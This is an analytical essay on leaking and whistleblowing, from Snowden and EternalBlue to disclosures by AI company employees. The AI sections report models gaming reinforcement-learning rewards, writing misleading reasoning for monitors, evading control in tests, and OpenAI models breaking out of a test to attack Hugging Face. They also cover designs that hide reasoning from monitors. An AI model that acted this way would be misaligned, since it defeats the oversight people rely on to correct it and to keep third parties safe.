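Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and President Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. The act ended the NSA's bulk collection of call records after a six-month transition. Telephone companies kept the records, and the agency needed court approval to obtain those connected with a particular search term.

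In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), another appeals court also held that the old telephone programme had broken the law, and added that it might have violated the Constitution. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, had been convicted with three other men in 2013 of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. The judges upheld the convictions because the illegal collection had not tainted the evidence at trial. After Snowden's leak, officials had cited the case as proof that the programme worked, but the judges read the classified record and wrote that it did not support the impression that the call records had been important to the investigation.

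Officials had therefore exaggerated the programme's benefits and concealed its scale. A federal privacy board had already reported in 2014 that it could find no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

After Americans learned about the two programmes, Congress ended one but kept PRISM, renewing the law behind it in 2018 and again in 2024 after long public arguments about its safeguards. A conduct disclosure is meant to leave such choices open, though some of Snowden's supporters regard the renewals as a failure.

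### The files that had nothing to do with privacy

The most serious official criticism of Snowden came from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (September 2016). The committee found that he had removed more than 1.5 million documents, and that the vast majority had nothing to do with individual privacy but concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes of great interest to America's adversaries. The Defense Department had reviewed all the documents and identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which related to military capabilities. The committee warned that if Russia or China had this information, American troops would be in greater danger in a future war.

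Snowden called the report "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). Barton Gellman, a *Washington Post* reporter who had received an archive from Snowden, replied at greater length in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He pointed out that the 1.5 million figure was a guess. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had said "we assume that he took" everything Snowden could reach, and the NSA's director could count only what Snowden had touched or might have downloaded. Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, told The Intercept that the number was "nonsensical" (*House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report*, 2016).

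Gellman also questioned what the committee counted as damage. After he reported that the NSA was breaking into the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, several companies encrypted those links. The encryption deprived the NSA of a source of intelligence but gave the companies' customers more privacy. He accepted that the leaks had done some harm but thought they had done much more good.

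These replies weaken the committee's number more than its main point. Neither Gellman nor Wizner offered a breakdown of everything Snowden took, and Greenwald had already described thousands of files as an instruction manual. The committee was also judging the files Snowden removed rather than those the public saw. By the committee's account, the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1% of the files by August 2016, which would be fewer than 1,500, so most of the published stories could be about surveillance even if most of the archive was not.

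The committee also attacked Snowden's motives. It reported that he began downloading in bulk two weeks after a reprimand over an argument with his managers, and eight months before the misleading testimony to Congress that he later called his breaking point. The timing counts against that part of his account, but it does not show that a grudge was his real reason, since he gave up a well-paid career and could have sold the files. The committee's staff relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with Snowden's colleagues, without interviewing him or the colleagues directly.

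The committee found no evidence that Snowden had raised legal or moral objections inside the government, although he claimed to have told more than ten officials. It argued that he could have come to the committee itself. It conceded in its report that the main law on such complaints did not explicitly prohibit reprisals, but said a Defense Department regulation would have protected him. A bigger problem for its argument is that the intelligence committees already knew about the telephone programme, and in July 2013 the House committee's chairman and its senior Democrat helped defeat an attempt to end it. Delmas excuses insiders from using official routes that would be useless. Her argument is strong for the files about domestic surveillance, but it does not justify taking the military ones.

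### How a large cache becomes a mixed disclosure

An insider who discloses ten documents can read each one several times and cut out technical passages, but she cannot do this with a hundred thousand documents.

In November 2013 the NSA's director estimated that Snowden had given reporters between 50,000 and 200,000 documents. At one minute each, 50,000 documents would take more than 800 hours to read, or about five months of full-time work. Many classified documents run to dozens of pages of abbreviations, so seriously judging the harm they could do would take longer than a minute each. Snowden can't have checked every file he handed over with the care his statement suggests, though he may well have looked at them all. The House Intelligence Committee thought that even he probably did not know the full contents of what he had removed.

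Small mistakes also accumulate. If a careful reader overlooks something dangerous in one document out of every 10,000, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of documents. For 100 documents the chance is about 1%. For 50,000 it is more than 99%, and the reader should expect about five mistakes. An insider can therefore choose every document for what it reveals about conduct and still hand over some useful technical content. The disclosure has become a mixed one without any change in her intentions. Ellsberg had a much easier task when he withheld four volumes of a study that he had helped to write.

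Giving the archive to journalists reduces the risk but does not remove it. Journalists can release a few files at a time and consult experts and officials about each one. But they must guard everything they don't publish, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to try to steal it. Editors can also reveal secrets by mistake, as in January 2014, when *The New York Times* posted a document with names and operational details blacked out so badly that readers could recover them.

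An insider can avoid much of this by taking less. The Verizon order was a few pages long, and it gave the ACLU what it needed to sue. Snowden could reply, as Ellsberg did about the Vietnam study, that no single document would have shown the whole pattern. That argument could justify taking a selection of files about surveillance, but it is hard to see how it could justify removing hundreds of thousands of files about other things, if the committee's description of them is correct.

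### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, when they posted a sample of hacking tools and announced an auction for the rest. The auction attracted little money. Security companies recognised the style of a highly skilled hacking group they already associated with the NSA. The Intercept then confirmed the link by matching a code in the tools with one in an unpublished manual from Snowden's archive. The journalists who had Snowden's files had held the manual for three years without releasing any such tools.

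In April 2017 the group published its most damaging collection for free. It included EternalBlue, an *exploit* that worked against many versions of Microsoft Windows. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a patch, a software update that repairs the flaw, for the versions of Windows it still supports. |
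| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue. |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands payment, uses EternalBlue to spread. It infects more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, which uses EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, starts in Ukraine and destroys data on machines in about 65 countries. |

Microsoft did not say who had told it about the flaw. *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. The patch came a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it or still used old versions of Windows. Microsoft released a free patch for several of those versions only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

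WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office reported an estimate that hospitals and clinics had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, and the health department later put the cost at £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. A British security researcher stopped most of the spread on the first day, when he found that the program checked for a certain web address and shut down if the address existed. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

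NotPetya infected far fewer computers but did more financial damage. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000 infected machines, most of them in Ukraine, but the attack also hit the networks of several multinational companies. The drug company Merck reported losses of about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed an American government estimate that the total damage was more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

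Blaming the leak for the whole $10 billion would be unfair, because NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords and so reached some computers whose owners had installed the patch. Russian military hackers might also have managed a destructive attack without any leaked tool. The leak is much more strongly connected to WannaCry, which spread mainly through EternalBlue and appeared exactly four weeks after the leak. Its developers apparently had no comparable way to spread it before the leak.

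Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Some experts suspected Russian intelligence and others an insider. The FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, in August 2016 for hoarding a huge amount of classified material at home. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the group. The Shadow Brokers' motives are also unclear. They asked for money, mocked the NSA and posted political complaints in broken English that may have been a disguise. There is no good evidence that a principled insider was involved.

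The comparison with Snowden's leak is therefore about effects. emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a blog post critical of the House committee, lists the Shadow Brokers' leak among those that did more damage than Snowden's. That is a fair judgement of the visible harm, since EternalBlue harmed hospitals, factories and ports that had nothing to do with the NSA. The committee says that Snowden's leaks deprived the United States of intelligence sources that had saved lives, but the details remain classified.

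Computer owners could protect themselves from EternalBlue by installing a patch, but no patch can disable leaked AI weights on someone else's machine. Although the EternalBlue patch was available before the leak, more than 200,000 computers were not patched in time.

### Vault 7 and Joshua Schulte

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks published 8,761 documents and files from the CIA's hacking unit, the first part of a series it called Vault 7. The files described how the agency broke into telephones, computers and televisions. WikiLeaks said its source wanted a public debate about the security, use and democratic control of cyberweapons. It also said it would not distribute "armed" cyberweapons until people had agreed on how to analyse and disarm them. Julian Assange, its founder, offered to give technology companies the technical details first so they could repair their products.

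This policy was more careful than the one WikiLeaks had followed with some earlier leaks, and it distinguished between describing a tool and releasing it. But within a month WikiLeaks had published source code for Marble, software the CIA used to disguise the origin of its hacking programs. WikiLeaks argued that investigators could use the code to trace past attacks to the agency. In November it released the source code of Hive, a system for communicating with hacked computers, for similar reasons, and said the material contained no undisclosed flaws that others could exploit.

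WikiLeaks' reason for publishing the Marble code has some merit, because the victims of an attack have a legitimate interest in knowing who was responsible. But other hackers could also study the code to hide their own work, and investigators needed it less than WikiLeaks implied. The Vault 7 technical documents were enough for the security company Symantec, which in April 2017 compared them with malicious software it had already collected and linked the tools they described to attacks on at least 40 targets in 16 countries.

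No outbreak on the scale of WannaCry followed Vault 7, probably in part because WikiLeaks withheld most of the attack code. That decision was entirely up to WikiLeaks, because whoever supplied the archive had already lost control of the code in it.

American prosecutors identified the source as Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who had helped build the tools. They argued that he stole the archive in 2016 to take revenge on colleagues and managers after an office dispute. Schulte denied being the source and said the government had made him a scapegoat. A jury failed to agree on the main charges in 2020, but a second jury convicted him in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak and partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

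WikiLeaks and the prosecutors gave conflicting accounts of the source's motives. Schulte never claimed in court to have leaked for the public good, so it is hard to use him as an example of a principled insider. The archive would have been equally useful to criminals whatever his motives.

### Whether a description would have served as well

The best defence of leaking the tools is that the leak exposed a serious wrong. The NSA had apparently known for years about a flaw in software used by hospitals, banks and ordinary families, and kept it secret so that it could use the flaw itself, leaving everyone else vulnerable. After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed this practice and compared the theft of EternalBlue to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to report to manufacturers and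 which to keep. According to this defence, the government would have gone on hoarding flaws in secret without the leaks.

Whether hoarding flaws is wrong depends partly on how often other people find the same ones. A 2017 RAND study of one private collection estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of such flaws each year. A Harvard study the same year put the rate at 15% to 20%. Over five years, RAND's figure implies a chance of about one in four that someone else will find a given flaw. At 15% a year, the chance is more than one in two, which makes the case for telling the manufacturer much stronger.

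The public could have had this argument without seeing any code. An insider could have disclosed how many flaws the NSA was keeping, how long it had kept them, how many computers they affected and who had approved the decision. Voters need those facts to judge the policy, and EternalBlue contains none of them. It shows that the NSA had found one flaw, but officials told *The Washington Post* how long the agency had used it.

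Reporting on Snowden's files had already shown that describing a secret programme could prompt corrective action. In September 2013 *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included secretly weakening commercial encryption, and that it had influenced an international security standard. The report reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes gives the budget, the aims and passages from internal documents, but no method for breaking into any system. That month the American standards agency advised people to stop using a suspect part of the standard, and it withdrew that part in 2014. In December 2013 a White House review panel recommended that the government normally have software flaws repaired and leave them unrepaired only in rare cases.

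A defender of the tool leaks can reply that the panel's advice did not stop the NSA from keeping EternalBlue, and that officials can ignore or deny a description but could not deny WannaCry. This is true, but the proof came from attacks on hospitals. The repair did not require publication either, since Microsoft had issued its patch a month earlier, apparently after a private warning from the NSA. The theft probably forced the agency to give that warning, so the loss of the tools did some good, but publishing them led to the attacks.

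An insider who expects her claim to be denied can prove it privately by showing the flaw to the manufacturer, whose engineers can test it, and to an independent expert, as Vanunu did with Frank Barnaby. She would still be breaking the law if the material were classified, and she would have to trust the people she chose, but she would not be giving strangers the means to carry out an attack.

Even without the code, a description of a hacking tool can reveal enough for someone to build a working attack. Cisco, which makes network equipment, studied the Vault 7 documents in March 2017 and found a serious flaw affecting 318 of its products. WikiLeaks had not published the attack code, but the description was detailed enough for an outside researcher to build and publish a working attack in April, before Cisco released its fix in May. It would have been safer to give Cisco the technical description,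 wait for the fix and then tell the public what the CIA had known.

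## AI employees who told outsiders about withheld models and safety failures

The closest real case to an employee telling a reporter about a withheld model is an article that the news site Axios published on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about internal debates at the two companies, which make Claude and ChatGPT. The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed it was safe to release them.

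### What the Axios sources revealed and left out

The sources described rapid progress in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They also said that in internal tests the models had become difficult or impossible to control. Part of the trouble comes from *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. A more capable model gets better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. Researchers used to catch this by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. According to the sources, the most advanced models write out less of their reasoning, and some have produced a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

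Some of the sources thought researchers could still fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

Axios gave no test scores for the unreleased models and didn't explain how to build one. A rival would have learned very little, since every major developer uses reinforcement learning and researchers have written about this kind of cheating for years. The companies had also shown in public that they had strong unreleased models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with help from a research version of Claude. Rivals could learn more about what was possible from that proof than from the anonymous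 sources, but the sources also said that the companies were struggling to control such models, which the proof could not show.

The sources' claims are hard to check because they gave so little detail. Axios does not say how many of them worked at each company, and some worked at neither. Readers cannot tell which sources had run the tests and which had only heard about them from colleagues. A model that is "difficult to control" might break its limits in one test run out of a thousand or in half of them. The sources could have disclosed that rate without helping anyone build a model. Mordechai Vanunu's production figures helped a physicist judge whether he was genuine, even though one of them was badly wrong.

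OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company's releases might take longer because it had recently introduced stricter safety rules. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. In the remarks Axios quoted, neither spokesperson denied that their company had much stronger models or had trouble controlling them. The lack of a denial gives the report some support, though companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

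Neither company announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week before the report, according to Exame. The sources' warning therefore applied to particular unreleased systems, not to every new model.

Members of Congress reacted within hours. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Casar's suggestion would help verify their claims, since a committee could ask each witness what they had seen firsthand. It could also hear technical answers in private.

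### Why fear of release counts against leaking the weights

Many of the people Axios described thought the models were too dangerous to release even as a commercial product that the company could monitor and switch off. That concern was their reason for speaking to a reporter, and it was an even stronger reason not to put the weights on a public server, where the company would lose that control.

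Insiders who wanted training to stop also had no reason to leak the weights, because a leak would not stop training and would give other developers a better model to start from. An insider has a motive for uploading a model only if she thinks it is reasonably safe and objects mainly to the company's exclusive control. Axios does not report that anyone held that view. Some sources instead leaned toward keeping the strongest models inside the top AI companies, which could offer outsiders limited products based on them.

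That proposal should worry anyone who shares Theodore Hall's fear of a monopoly. If two companies keep the most capable models to themselves, they gain an advantage over everyone else, and the public has to trust them to use it well. After the Axios report, the Tennessee Holler, a news outlet, asked why companies should keep power and funding for models they consider too dangerous. People could debate that question because the sources had spoken, and nobody needed a copy of a model to do so.

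Employees have also expressed their fears openly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Employees could evidently state a general opinion under their own names, but the Axios sources described test results and internal arguments, which an employer is much more likely to treat as confidential.

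Their motives remain partly unknown. Unnamed sources may have grievances or favour one side in an internal dispute. But a source with bad motives can still be right, and the argument against leaking the weights applies to anyone who believes these sources.

### The ignored warnings at OpenAI

Two months earlier, employees had given reporters much better evidence about a narrower matter. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (*The New York Times*, 29 September 2026) that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. Months later, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked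 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

The reporters had seen the emails, so readers did not have to rely only on an anonymous source's memory. The emails recorded what the executives knew and the reason they gave for going ahead. Readers did not need technical knowledge of the models to see that the executives had put the release date first.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it took safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. It later provided some evidence for the employees' complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, at the end of October, OpenAI said it had replayed the events of the Hugging Face attack and its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours in advance. The replay suggests that better monitoring could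 have given OpenAI time to act, although it does not prove that earlier monitors would have worked as well, because the company built these after the attack.

The disclosure also helped members of Congress check what OpenAI had told them. Casar had written to the company over the summer and received a reply on 31 August. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote again, noting that the reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings, an omission they would probably have missed without the newspaper report. They asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

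Publishing news of weak security is risky because attackers learn where to look. *The New York Times* kept that risk low. Its article, which DT Next carried under the same title, reports that the security company Hacktron privately told OpenAI in July about a way into its systems. OpenAI's security chief first complained about the researchers' methods, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Another group found a flaw that exposed users' private chats, and the group's analyst said OpenAI had fixed it. In both cases the researchers went to the company before speaking to the newspaper. Employees also said that hackers were still warning OpenAI about open flaws. That might encourage attackers to search for them, but few would have needed the encouragement after the Hugging Face attack.

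Further accounts suggest that the problem was long-standing. In 2024 two people told *The New York Times* that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of its AI designs. Executives had told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). In November 2026 five people told Reuters that employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders about security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to these people, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it stored its most sensitive work separately and that the main code store did not contain model weights, according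 to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

An insider could have proved the weakness existed by copying some of that code and giving it to a reporter. Edward Snowden took the NSA's "blueprints" partly to show that his claims were true. The people who spoke to Reuters apparently only described the problem. OpenAI disputed how much an employee could see, but its reply was detailed enough to show that the warnings concerned a real system.

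### GPT-6.1 Astra

The public learned about one withheld model from its developer, OpenAI. On 28 September 2026, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to DT Next. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same day that OpenAI was shelving the model. In a statement on 18 November, OpenAI confirmed the decision and named GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it had held back because it needed more time, Infobae reports.

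Employees contributed to this decision by raising concerns inside the company, and the executives acted on them. Insiders may have spoken to *The Wall Street Journal*, but the company agreed to the disclosure of the model's name, the decision and the official reason. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a poor example of an insider exposing a secret. It shows that a company can announce that it is withholding a model, and say why, without revealing anything about how the model works.

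OpenAI's account leaves out details about its conduct that an insider could usefully disclose. The company first said that it would not release the model, but its November statement presents the decision as a delay. An insider might know which tests the model failed, how often it failed them, and whether employees kept using it. Those facts would not enable an outsider to run the model, but they matter because, as Anthropic's spokesperson said, a model can be dangerous without leaving the company.

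Outsiders can also have outdated information about things a company isn't trying to hide. In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to continue a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. According to OpenAI's November statement, the company paused training and evaluation of those models from 20 September to 1 October. If this was the same pause, it had ended four weeks before the members asked OpenAI to continue it.

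### Three dismissals over an outside researcher

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they denied leaking any. The best account of the dispute is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

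The dispute began with a concern about monitoring. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang and others, arguing that AI companies should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. In the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and colleagues at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

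Korbak had another reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and had made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the records. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later the company called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

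Each of them describes a different explanation from the company:

| Researcher | What OpenAI told them, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had broken the company's trust by the way he communicated with METR. | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong. |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. | He never shared any. |
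| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. |

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes Balesni's denial. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's post on X, where he said he believed the real reason for his firing was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

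On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

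OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor its models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the reply.

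That agreement is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have endorsed such popular recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. Publishing the rules that the letter requested would have been more persuasive, because employees could then have compared them with what the three said they had done.

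An OpenAI spokeswoman later told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason. She also said that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, but she did not explain what it did object to. In their letter, the House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

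By the researchers' account, Balesni shared a proposal with permission, and Korbak talked to an investigator because his employer had assigned him to. If so, neither made an unauthorised disclosure, and "whistleblowers" is not quite the right word for them. OpenAI's account is that at least one of them passed on protected information, in which case it would matter a great deal what that information was.

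### How one message can fall into two categories

Suppose a researcher tells someone outside the company that its newest model uses a design that lets it reason without writing the steps down. This can be both a conduct disclosure and a capability disclosure. The researcher may consider it the first because the company chose to make its model harder to supervise, and his employer may consider it the second because it tells competitors which design made the model better.

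On 9 September 2026, before the dismissals, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had assessed how technical changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of its agents. In published research, *recurrent depth* means that a language model runs some of its layers repeatedly, instead of once, before it produces the next word. This lets the model do more work on a problem without writing anything that a monitor could read.

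These terms helped a senator ask a precise question about accountability. They could also help a rival slightly. Recurrent depth was already in the research literature, so the valuable news would be that a leading company had used it successfully in a large model, which is what Nick Bostrom calls an idea hazard. A criminal could do nothing with that news, and a rival would still need the training recipe, the computing power and months of experiments.

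OpenAI can argue for secrecy on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. Pachocki called The Information's article "confused" but also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If rivals learn that such a design works, they have more reason to copy it, which safety researchers don't want. Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about graphite for a similar reason. An employee who wants AI models to remain monitorable might therefore do best to keep the design secret.

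Balesni wanted companies to promise not to use certain designs, but they could hardly agree on a ban without describing what it covered. Outside experts would also need some technical detail to judge whether a company was keeping its promise. Balesni tried to meet both needs by removing the secrets from his proposal. It could define the forbidden designs by their effect, such as any in which a model does much more reasoning than it writes down, without revealing what OpenAI had built.

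The effect matters more to the general public than the design does. Blumenthal notes in his letter that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor. A disclosure could show how much harder by giving the share of rule-breaking that monitors caught in the old model and in the new one. A voter or legislator could use those two numbers, and a rival engineer would learn almost nothing from them.

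The recipient also affects the classification. Greenblatt worked for a small non-profit that could not train a model like Astra, so he could not have used a design detail to build one, but he could use it to work out what monitors would miss. The risk to OpenAI was that he might repeat it to a reporter or a competitor, and the leak investigation was about that risk. Michael Walzer's test is whether a discloser can predict what the recipient will do. Korbak had good grounds for trusting Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's own investigator had hired, but OpenAI was entitled to decide which channels Korbak used.

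Other companies set similar limits on what outsiders can see. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but excluded categories of information such as model architectures (the models' internal designs) because it thought they were likely to leak. OpenAI ran a trial with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. Neither arrangement requires an employee to decide alone what an outsider may see, which protects both the employee and the company, but the companies still choose what to withhold from the people checking them.

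Outsiders cannot settle who was right about the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly said what information it thinks the three mishandled or which rule it thinks each broke. The researchers have not published the proposal as Greenblatt received it. The deleted Signal messages might have cleared or incriminated them. Korbak says people across Silicon Valley use disappearing messages as basic security, which is plausible, but the deletion also prevents anyone from checking what he wrote. The Information has not identified its source, so outsiders cannot trace its article to anyone.

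The lack of a written explanation counts somewhat against OpenAI, because the company could have described the category of information without revealing its contents. But employers have legal and privacy reasons for saying little about dismissals, so their silence does not prove a pretext. An independent reviewer could compare what OpenAI approved with whatever messages survive, and publish a conclusion without the technical details.

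In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that year that he had removed a sensitive reference before sharing it, and that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. If that is accurate, OpenAI treated a forecast as secret even though it would not help anyone build the technology. Aschenbrenner thought he was really dismissed for sending the board a memo about weak security, but OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

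Uncertainty about the rules can also change how employees disclose information. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. An employee who might lose her job even for a permitted conversation with an evaluator may prefer to speak anonymously to a reporter. The company then has less influence over what she reveals, and the public cannot question her.

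### The allegation about Huawei's models

In July 2025 a self-described employee of Huawei, the Chinese technology company, posted a long account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, alleging that a Huawei team had built on rivals' models and presented the results as its own. An anonymous group called HonestAGI had just argued that one of Huawei's Pangu models was derived from Qwen, a model made by its rival Alibaba. Huawei's AI laboratory had denied this, saying it had developed and trained the model independently.

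The post was a conduct disclosure. It described how the team had allegedly made its models and misled others about them, but it contained no weights. It also gave readers no new capability, since Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights for anyone to download and build on. If the account was true, Huawei's wrong was hiding where the work came from. The author stayed anonymous, so readers could not confirm that he or she had worked at Huawei.

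Weights usually reveal little about an institution's conduct, but they are relevant evidence when a company is accused of copying them. HonestAGI could examine the Pangu model because Huawei had published its weights a few days earlier. The group measured how widely the weights varied within certain parts of each layer and compared the pattern across layers with Qwen's. It reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because models trained separately by different companies may also have similar patterns.

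An insider who suspected the same of an unpublished model could use this method without leaking the model. She could take the measurements inside the company and disclose only the results, perhaps a few hundred numbers for a model with billions of weights. Outsiders could compare these with the public model but couldn't use them to run the secret one. They would still have to trust that she had measured the right files, so it would be better to have an independent expert watch her do it.

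## AI model weights and code that left company control

The Huawei post contained an accusation but no model. Between 2023 and 2026, several other AI companies lost control of model weights or code. None of the best-known cases involves an employee known to have leaked a leading model's weights on principle, and the two best-known leaks of weights involved models weaker than the best of their day. The record is incomplete because a company may miss a theft or keep quiet about it, and an anonymous uploader may have acted on principles that nobody recorded.

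### LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them. Nobody has publicly established who this was or why they did it. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it continued to give researchers access.

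Anyone with a suitable computer could now use the models. Within days, a programmer named Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest one on a laptop. Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to take down material related to the leak, but it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

The leak helped more people join a wave of cheap experiments. That spring a university team spent about $300 training one of the LLaMA models into a chatbot called Vicuna. Because of Meta's licence, the team published only the differences between its weights and Meta's, which users had to add to a copy of the original. People without Meta's approval could use the leaked files for this. But approved researchers could have run the same experiments without the leak, so it was only partly responsible for the wave.

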